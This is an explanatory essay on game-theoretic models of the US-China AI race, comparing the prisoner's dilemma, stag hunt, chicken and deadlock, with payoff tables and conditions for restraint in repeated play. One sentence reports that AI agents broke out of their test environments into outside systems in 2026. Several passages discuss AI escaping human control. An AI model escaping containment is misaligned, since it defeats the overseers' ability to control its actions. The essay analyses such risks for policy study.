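# The US-China AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and when trust-building can change the game

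## The prisoner's dilemma and the two countries it is applied to

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each have a reason to act against the other, but if both do, both end up worse off than if neither had. Many people describe the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence this way. In their view, each country speeds up regardless of what the other does, though both would be safer if both went slower. They usually see the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Other analysts think a different game fits the facts better. Which game applies largely determines what talks and promises between the two governments could achieve.

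### The two prisoners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and hold them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes both the same offer, and each must decide whether to confess before learning what the other did. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for possessing firearms.

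Tanya should confess whatever Cinque does. If he stays silent, confessing frees her, while silence gets her a token sentence. If he confesses, confessing gets her early parole, while silence gets her the long sentence. The same reasoning applies to Cinque, so both confess and go to prison, though they would have received only token sentences if both had stayed silent.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game with this structure in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then focused on military strategy, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

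Each state can race, speeding up AI development at the expense of safety, or restrain itself, developing AI more slowly and safely. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use almost the same pair of moves, an "accelerated" and a "baseline" strategy, in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They also assume that governments steer the companies that build the systems. This assumption, common to most models of the race, is a large simplification for both countries.

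Each country has four possible payoffs. T ("temptation") is what it gets by racing alone, R ("reward") is what it gets when both restrain, P ("punishment") is what it gets when both race, and S ("sucker") is what it gets by restraining alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A move is dominant if it is better whatever the other player does. Racing is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma because T > R and P > S. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

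### Four games from one list of payoffs

Each swap of two adjacent payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produces a different game. In the tables below, each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) but don't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S

| | China restrains | China races |
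|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Swapping T and R turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone.

Stag hunt: R > T > P > S

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
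| US restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it thought a hurried victory would leave it with a technology it could not control.

Swap R and P instead, and the game is deadlock.

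Deadlock: T > P > R > S

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this case, both countries would rather race together than restrain together, perhaps because they expect large benefits from the technology and think the dangers are small. There is no outcome that both would prefer to racing, so they have nothing to coordinate on.

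The remaining swap, between P and S, gives the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

Chicken: T > R > S > P

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| US races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual racing is now the worst result for both countries, as a collision is for the drivers. In each of the two equilibria, one country races and the other gives way, and each wants to convince the other that it will keep racing.

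Behaviour alone often won't reveal which of these games two countries are playing. Both countries would race in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock, and both racing is also one of the two stable outcomes of a stag hunt. Telling the games apart requires knowing how each government ranks outcomes that have not happened, above all whether it would still race if it were certain that the other was holding back.

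### What an assurance can change

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the two sides choose once and never meet again, the United States would race even if Beijing gave it a completely convincing assurance that China would restrain. It would get 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining. It does not need to guess what China will do, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player has to know only its own payoffs. The assurance would make no difference in deadlock either. In chicken it would harm China, because the best reply to a rival that is certain to restrain is to race.

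In a stag hunt, the same assurance can decide the outcome. The United States gets 4 by restraining alongside China and 3 by racing, so once it believes the assurance, it restrains. The obstacle was a lack of trust, which here means how likely each side thinks the other is to restrain if it does so itself. Trust in this sense doesn't require liking the other side or sharing its values. Abraham and colleagues make the same distinction between the two games. An attempt to coordinate on the slower course is likely to fail in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a stag hunt mutual restraint is as stable as mutual racing once both sides have settled on it. They add that in either game a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so they stress verification, meaning ways to check whether the other side keeps its commitments without taking its word.

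If the prisoners could sign an enforceable contract with a heavy penalty for confessing, the penalty would lower T and the dilemma would disappear. States have no court to hold them to such a contract. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), a standard treatment of these games between states, starts from the premise that no authority stands above governments, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. The conditions it lists that can still favour cooperation include the order of the payoffs and the "shadow of the future", which is how much later rounds count in a decision taken now.

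The two countries may rank the outcomes differently. Suppose one would hold back if its rival did, the other would race regardless, and each knows the other's ranking. The first country expects its rival to race, and because it prefers P to S, it races too. Both then get P, though both prefer R. A stag-hunt ranking on one side is therefore not enough for mutual restraint, and a government that is willing to hold back if its rival does may behave exactly like one that is not.

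Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts between states that people use them to explain. Their payoff tables leave a lot out. For instance, they treat what counts as restraint as settled, though in a real negotiation that may be most of what the two sides argue about. The tables are most useful for stating precisely what calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma implies, which is that each government would race even if it knew its rival was restraining itself.

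### What the two countries could coordinate on

"Coordination on AI safety" can mean a hotline or a worldwide ban. Each version gives the two moves a different content.

| Subject | To restrain | To race |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Warn the other government when an AI system escapes control | Keep the incident secret |
| Shared testing practice | Run common tests for dangerous abilities before release | Release without them |
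| Human control of weapons | Keep a person in the decision to fire | Let software decide, for speed |
| A slower pace | Hold research on the most capable systems below full speed | Go at full speed |
| A halt to superintelligence | Stop at a common limit | Keep building |

A country's loss from showing restraint alone differs greatly from row to row. A government that sends alerts and gets none back gives away some information about its systems, but it may also stop the other side from mistaking a runaway program for an attack. For some incidents, that could make sending a warning the better move whatever the other side does, and then there is no dilemma. A country that tests alone loses some time but gets a safer product. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a typical stag hunt, a race for capabilities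 as a typical prisoner's dilemma, and brinkmanship as chicken.

The weapons row can contain more than one game. In one scenario from that set, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones. If only the rival limits them, the minister's country gains a decisive edge in the air. If only the minister's country does, the rival dominates the region. Both would prefer a verifiable limit to an arms race, so the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is plausibly a different game. It would save minutes but expose the state to an accidental war started by its own software, so a government might well prefer to keep people in charge provided its rival did too.

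After AI agents broke out of their test environments and into outside systems in 2026, industry leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier, the leading edge of AI capability. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines this as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories use for it, while continuing to use AI. A halt to superintelligence development goes much further. If one country halts alone, its position depends on what the other builds. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether building superintelligence alone would be a victory or a disaster.

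Two states can therefore be in several games at once, and some evidence suggests that it is rarely clear from descriptions of AI risks which games apply. Cobben and colleagues had a language model compare 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks with six standard games. It found strategic interaction in 604 of them, and each of those fitted three games on average. The researchers had instructed the model to match generously, which partly explains the average. Still, when two people sorted 30 of the finished scenarios, which stated what each side stood to gain or lose, they agreed on 26. The ambiguity seems to come from phrases like "arms race", and it mostly goes away once someone spells out the outcomes.

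Failure to agree on a halt is therefore weak evidence about whether the US and China could agree on incident alerts, and a working alert line would be weak evidence that they could agree on a halt. But the games are connected, because an alert about an escaped model also reveals something about how capable the model is, and a government racing for capability may keep quiet for that reason alone.

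### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The United States leads in both models and computing capacity, by months in models and by a large multiple in computing.

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model, while the best American ones are closed. The lag of open models behind closed ones is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the strongest open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 93 days on December 3, 2026, up from 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

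Other estimates are higher. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. As Raschka points out, laboratories also have models they have not released, so three months is probably a low estimate of the gap between the two frontiers.

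The difference in computing capacity is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the common unit, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply, and sales figures to estimate which chips it holds. The site is probably among the largest in China. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. For the two countries as a whole, Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity, and Parrack estimates about nine times.

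Export controls and money account for much of this. American rules keep the most advanced chips out of China, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the about $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

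Counting only the data centres in China understates the computing power Chinese companies can use. China's remote access to foreign data centres amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud"). The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and not far short of Colossus 2's. China also has spare electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, see the expansion of its power supply as a way to narrow the gap.

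These figures affect the payoffs, especially S, the payoff for restraining alone. A one-sided American slowdown could erase a three-month lead. Parrack argues that the United States could slow down anyway, because its real advantage is in computing. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability and so regain lost ground. He also warns that the lead in models is worth little if China can steal them or copy their methods. If China restrained alone, it would already be behind and would have far fewer chips for catching up later, so its S is probably lower than the American one, a difference that symmetric payoff tables cannot show.

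## One-shot models: which game is it?

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether racing alone (T) is worth more than mutual restraint (R). Several models since 2024 have put numbers on this comparison. All the versions described here are one-shot games.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than ten years, and to let its owner find and destroy even a rival's nuclear submarines. Because he thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive, he doubts that any treaty would hold. In his view, the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much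 by secretly building more. An agreement to have no warheads would be unstable, because a country that cheated could quickly dominate the others. He thinks an agreement to forgo superintelligence would have the same weakness.

Aschenbrenner takes the dangers seriously. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can use part of it for safety, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment. In his view, the United States could offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. He sees no room to slow down if the lead is only two months.

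The commentator Hunter Ash put the argument more bluntly in a 2026 tweet, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. A country with nuclear weapons can refrain from using them, and does so because the other side could retaliate. Ash argues that AGI is different because building it and "firing" it are the same act. If a country held back while its rival secretly built AGI and kept control of it, that country would have nothing to retaliate with and would lose. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

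In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also write of a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma" in which countries, to avoid falling behind in capability, skimp on checking what their AI systems do.

These arguments mix the temptation to win while a rival stands still with the fear of standing still while the rival wins. Aschenbrenner mentions both in a single sentence. Temptation puts T above R, which distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Fear puts P above S, which is true of both games. Showing that both governments dread falling behind is therefore not enough to show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

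### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues reduce the comparison to four quantities. In their model, exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI. That country receives A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both race or both restrain, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the restraining country develops it with probability x, which is less than one half. If either races, both lose c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the system, misuse and war.

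The payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The term (0.5 − x) is how much a country improves its odds by racing against a rival that restrains, and (A − B) is how much better it is to come first than second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if their product exceeds c, and a stag hunt if c is larger. In both cases P exceeds S by an amount that does not depend on c, because once the rival is racing, the danger exists anyway and restraint only worsens a country's odds.

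If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the temptation to race is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The game changes when c exceeds 2.4.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 7.4 | 6 | 5 | 2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |

One way to read c is as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If that loss is 100 on this scale, c = 1 corresponds to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and c = 3 to a 3 percent chance. A rise of two percentage points would then change the game from one in which a rival's promise is useless to one in which a believable promise is enough.

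The game can also become a stag hunt without greater danger. With c still at 1, this happens if x rises above 0.375, which could occur if cutting safety work turned out to add little speed. It also happens if B rises above about 6.7, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI with whoever comes second could have the same effect as new evidence of danger.

Which game the model produces depends on how the cost c changes with the number of racers. Abraham and colleagues make c the same whether one country races or both do, though they acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. Suppose c is 1 for everyone if one country races and 4 if both do. P then falls to 2, below S at 2.6, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken. They dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI, but they consider it only under odd assumptions, such as a careful country being more likely than a reckless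 one to come first.

### How likely does doom have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a simpler model to check Ash's figure of 50 percent. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side loses control of it with probability q, and then both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first.

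Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Restraint is better when

q > W / (W + D)

The crossover is at 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure therefore fits someone who thinks that losing human control over the future, and probably going extinct, is no worse than winning is good.

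The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because that affects P and S, and the crossover depends only on T and R. The fear Ash describes is a good reason to demand assurance, and it raises the level of trust needed for restraint. But it gives a country no reason to race against a rival it knows has stopped.

The post also uses Ash's nuclear comparison to argue against Ash. Building nuclear weapons may be a prisoner's dilemma, but using them is a stag hunt under plausible assumptions. In the post's example, a country gets 0 if nobody strikes, −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, −4 if both strike and −5 if only the enemy does. Neither country wants to attack a peaceful rival, but each would rather strike if it expects the other to. Launching a superintelligence that might escape control resembles using nuclear weapons, because it can ruin the country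 that does it even if no enemy retaliates.

Both models compare the payoff from cheating (T) with the payoff from mutual restraint (R), but they define restraint differently. In the RAND model, countries that show restraint still develop AGI, only more slowly, so a country that cheats only improves its odds of winning the race. In the LessWrong model, they build nothing, so a country that cheats gets the whole prize. Other things equal, countries are therefore more tempted to break a halt than a slowdown.

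### Arguments for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman try to refute the case for racing using its own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival that expected to lose the race would have reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip plants before the system was built. An AI able to overwhelm any army could also overwhelm the country that built it. Only very rapid progress would produce so large an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the country could control it, the few people in charge would hold more power than a liberal democracy could check.

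They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing, with 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round for the game that the text describes.)

The argument depends heavily on its assumption about survival. If a state wants only to survive, victory gives it little that mutual restraint would not. W is then tiny compared with D, so the crossover is close to zero and almost any real chance of doom produces a stag hunt. The argument is weaker for a government that also wants supremacy for its own sake, because its W is larger.

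Their claim that the prize and the danger grow together is harder to dismiss. In the numerical example, doubling A − B from 8 to 16 raises the crossover from c = 2.4 to c = 4.8. If a technology worth twice as much is more than twice as dangerous, the larger prize makes restraint easier to sustain. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent and list this among their model's limitations.

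Katzke and Futerman don't think a stag hunt guarantees restraint. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build, even though it would prefer that nobody did and thinks China will probably hold back.

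Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in two steps.

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes mutual racing worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each country still prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Persuading governments that a race would be terrible does not by itself remove the temptation to race alone.

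The second revision lowers T because winning may be worth less than its advocates suppose. AI progress may be continuous, in which case a country might dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one a single step behind. Laggards can also imitate the leader's models, steal them or sabotage the data centres that run them. The two philosophers say that racing is then no longer dominant. It still weakly dominates restraint, since it is just as good against a rival that restrains and better against one that races. Their payoffs therefore sit on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. They deduct nothing from T for the risk that a country racing alone could lose control of its AI, and any such deduction would make the game a stag hunt.

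*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the same doubt about the prize. If a country reached AGI a year or two before China and then let China catch up, A − B would be small. If it used its lead to stop China from catching up, it would probably have to coerce a nuclear power, and that prospect would give China a reason to attack early.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that the game is a stag hunt without assuming any catastrophe. They point out that one country's use of an AI model does not prevent another from using it, as the downloadable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek show. For them, the stag is both commercial gains and avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the other side's threat and escalating. This argument seems right for much of the trade in AI, but it is weaker for military uses, where one side's gain in relative strength is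 the other's loss, however easy the software is to copy.

### When one country is ahead

The models so far mostly treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each country either races, accepting a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes its system safe but slower to arrive. A country that pauses can still win. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe reduces both countries' payoffs by C. In the harshest version, a country that loses to a safe rival gets 0.

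Depending on the size of the lead and of C, the countries end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both to race. The prisoner's dilemma falls in this world.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

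The boundaries below follow from their formulas. The uncertainty parameter, which sets how loosely winning depends on capability, is at the lower of the two values they plot.

| Size of the lead | Leader's chance of winning if both make the same move | Mutual racing is stable if C is below | Mutual pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
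| 0.2 | 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

A mutual race is most stable when the countries are evenly matched, because cutting corners changes the result most in a close contest. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but if only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent and the other's falls to 18 percent. A race between evenly matched countries remains stable even if catastrophe is eight times as bad as a safe win is good.

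Once C is above 1.4, by contrast, a leader with the largest lead in the table prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. Pausing while the laggard races lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but makes any win safe. Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution holds up in this model.

The laggard, however, can exploit that caution by racing while the leader pauses, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. It would otherwise have missed most of those wins, so it accepts the added danger unless C is above 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the result is Subversion. More reassurance from the leader would not help, because the laggard already expects the leader to pause.

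Greater uncertainty about who would win makes restraint easier. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the boundaries for evenly matched countries from 8.9 and 1.6 to about 2.2 and 0.8, because neither side can then rely on a sprint to decide who wins.

Safe Harmony has no counterpart among the RAND model's main cases, because in those cases both countries lose c if either races, even if the careful one wins. Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on how safely the winner behaved, which seems more realistic for loss of control. Under their rule, the example with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2 becomes a stag hunt at c = 3 instead of c = 2.4. Above c = 12, restraint is the better move whatever the rival does, because a careful country that keeps competing may prevent the catastrophe by winning.

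It is unclear which row of the table describes the United States and China. The best Chinese models are perhaps three months behind, which suggests the two countries are nearly level, but the United States has seven to nine times China's computing capacity, which suggests a large gap. Nobody has a way to convert either figure into the model's measure of a lead. If the countries are nearly level, they might lack only trust, but if the gap is large, China might have reason to race even if it trusted the United States completely.

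### Testing the premises

None of these models includes a measurement of how dangerous racing is, and governments act on the danger they perceive. If the true value of c were 3 but both governments believed it was 1, they would act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues reply that perceptions are changing, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but weak evidence of what value leaders in Washington or Beijing would give c. Both governments would also have to change their minds, because the game is a stag hunt only if both rank the outcomes that way. Still, beliefs about danger can respond to evidence, so a prisoner's dilemma based on them need not be permanent.

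Another objection is that some leaders may care more about winning than about avoiding any loss. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the winner could use all the resources within humanity's reach for their own values, which might outweigh the harm of doom. If winning were four times as good as doom is bad, the crossover would be 80 percent, and few people think the risk is that high. The commenter doubts that real decision-makers reason this way, but adds that a leader who hoped advanced AI would defeat ageing might have a personal reason to hurry.

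The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a related attitude, in which states see losing sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the threat of destruction no longer deters them. But this concerns how bad losing would be, which does not affect the crossover. A government that would rather risk destruction than submit may still prefer that nobody builds the technology, but it needs strong evidence that the other side has stopped.

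Concern with relative power weakens the case for a stag hunt more. If a state cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, the shared cost c cancels out. In the numerical example, racing alone is then worth 4.8, restraining alone −4.8, and mutual racing and mutual restraint both 0, however great the danger. Racing is therefore the better move whatever the rival does, and mutual restraint is no better than mutual racing.

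At c = 3, a much milder form of rivalry turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A government only has to count each unit its rival receives as a loss of more than one-ninth of a unit to itself. The best reply is that outranking a rival is worth little to a state that doesn't survive. The weight a government must put on its rival's gains rises with the shared loss, reaching about 0.6 at c = 10. Rivalry is therefore more likely to prevent cooperation on moderate dangers than on those that both governments believe could destroy them.

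A leader might also be in deadlock, preferring mutual racing to mutual restraint. In the LessWrong model, suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and that one side has a three-in-four chance of winning a mutual race. That side would rather both race than both halt if the chance of doom is below about 5 percent. Its payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma between 5 and 10 percent and a stag hunt above 10 percent. The deadlock arises because a halt gives up the leader's advantage. A slower pace that preserved its lead would be easier for the leader to accept, but the laggard would then have less reason to agree.

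The two countries may also face unequal risks. Abraham and colleagues note that one may be better able to push the harm of a badly controlled AI onto others. If racing lowers one country's payoff by 3 and the other's by 1, both race, as they do when they only perceive the danger differently. Unequal risk matters more for accidents or misuse that mainly hurt one country than for an AI that escapes everyone's control, which threatens both populations. A side payment could help. In the numerical example, the less exposed country would prefer mutual restraint if it could count on receiving more than about 6.7 after coming second.

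The last premise is that countries make the choice. Companies build the most advanced systems, and a company may bear only part of the harm it risks. If racing does a country 3 units of harm but the company responsible would bear only one of them, the company faces a prisoner's dilemma while its government faces a stag hunt. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which firms keep the gains from deploying AI that nobody has properly checked while everyone else carries much of the risk. They propose liability rules and compulsory insurance to make firms pay for the risk. Governments can impose such rules on their own companies, but not on each other.

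Governments also have internal games. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years and may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger to the nation might seem like a benefit to the officials or executives who would hold that power.

Restraint is harder when several companies are racing, even if each would prefer it. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, yet their companies continue to compete. That is compatible with a stag hunt in which no company trusts all the others to hold back. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is only 59 percent. A national law binding every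 domestic company could solve that problem within one country, but the US and Chinese governments would each still have to decide whether the other would enforce a similar law.

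## Repeated play: what the future can enforce

The US and Chinese governments choose between racing and restraint repeatedly, as they set budgets, approve data centres and revise export rules every year. Each can look at what the other did before choosing again. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a true prisoner's dilemma, because if one country races today, the other may retaliate later.

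### Punishing a breach

Two simple strategies show how this works. A country playing tit-for-tat shows restraint in the first round, then copies its rival's previous move in each later round. A country playing grim trigger shows restraint until its rival races once, then races in every round after that.

In the running example with c = 1, the payoffs are T = 7.4, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 2.6. Suppose for now that these payoffs apply to both countries in every round. If both play the grim trigger, a country that keeps restraining gets 6 each round. If it races, it gets 7.4 once and 5 in every later round, so it gains 1.4 now and loses 1 in each round after that.

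Whether that is a good bargain depends on the shadow of the future. Let w be the weight of the next round, so that a payoff next round counts w times as much as the same payoff now, the one after that w² times as much, and so on. Restraint is at least as good as a breach if

R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w)

which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.4 / 2.4, or about 0.583. A government will therefore show restraint if it values next year at 90 percent of this year, but not if it values next year at 50 percent.

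A country that plans to race permanently faces the same condition against tit-for-tat. It could instead race once, then restrain itself while its rival retaliates for one round. It would receive T and then S instead of R twice, which is unprofitable if w is at least (T − R) / (R − S), or 0.41. Since 0.583 is the higher threshold, it is the one that matters for both strategies in this example.

The folk theorem generalises this result. When players are patient enough, equilibrium can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure against a rival bent on hurting it. In the example, each country can secure 5 by racing. Both do better than that under mutual restraint, but also if the United States races one round in ten while China always restrains, which gives the United States about 6.1 and China about 5.7 on average. Racing in every round also remains an equilibrium.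 Repetition therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, and the two governments would still have to agree on the terms.

All of this depends on an open-ended future. Suppose both countries know that round 20 is the last. Nobody can punish a breach after round 20, so both race in it. Since they will race in round 20 regardless, restraint in round 19 earns no reward, and they race then too. The same argument applies to round 18 and so on back to round 1. People in laboratory experiments often don't play this way, but the argument shows how a known final round can undermine restraint.

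### When AGI ends the game

The arrival of AGI could be that kind of end. A country that gets a decisive technology by cheating may have little to fear from a rival that starts racing afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which countries race to deploy AGI even when they expect to lose by it, because coming second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. That conclusion seems too quick, because the grim trigger also leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged. It works by attaching later consequences to today's move, so it can only work if there are later rounds.

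Abraham and colleagues built a repeated version of their model to deal with this. In each round, both countries choose whether to race. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they choose again. Otherwise, one of them develops it, both receive the one-shot payoffs for that round's moves, and the game ends. Neither country knows in advance which round will be the last, so they can't reason backward from it. The countries can also earn interim returns from ordinary AI in the rounds before AGI.

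Leave those interim returns aside for a moment. If both countries always restrain, each gets R whenever AGI arrives. A country that breaches the grim trigger gets T if AGI arrives in that same round, and P if it arrives later. Restraint therefore holds if

R ≥ (1 − p)T + pP

or p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). The chance that the game continues has simply replaced w, and the threshold is again 0.583. One way to read this ratio is as the lowest chance of an answer arriving in time that still deters a breach. With yearly rounds, a p of 0.583 means an average wait for AGI of 2.4 years.

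The threshold falls sharply as the danger grows, from 0.79 when c = 0.5 to 0.17 when c = 2. Even a danger too small to turn the one-shot game into a stag hunt can therefore support restraint if AGI is far enough away.

Interim returns could easily upset this. As p approaches 1, the model's condition for restraint becomes that mutual restraint earns more in each interim round than mutual racing. Abraham and colleagues present this as a way for cooperation to last, but faster development often brings better products and weapons, so racing may well earn more. At p = 0.9 there are nine interim rounds on average. If a country earned just 0.1 more in each interim round in which it raced, a breach would be worth 6.14 against 6 for restraint, and the grim trigger would fail. A longer wait would make a breach more attractive still. Interim returns would instead support restraint if accidents or public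 distrust made hurried systems less profitable than careful ones. Nobody has measured which case applies.

### Slow detection

So far the rival has answered a breach in the very next round. Abraham and colleagues do not include a detection delay, but their model is easy to extend. Suppose a country can race alone for k rounds before its rival finds out and responds. It gets T if AGI arrives within those k rounds and P if AGI arrives later, so without interim returns restraint holds if

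pᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

At p = 0.9, a delay of five rounds passes, since 0.9⁵ is 0.590. A delay of six rounds gives 0.531 and fails.

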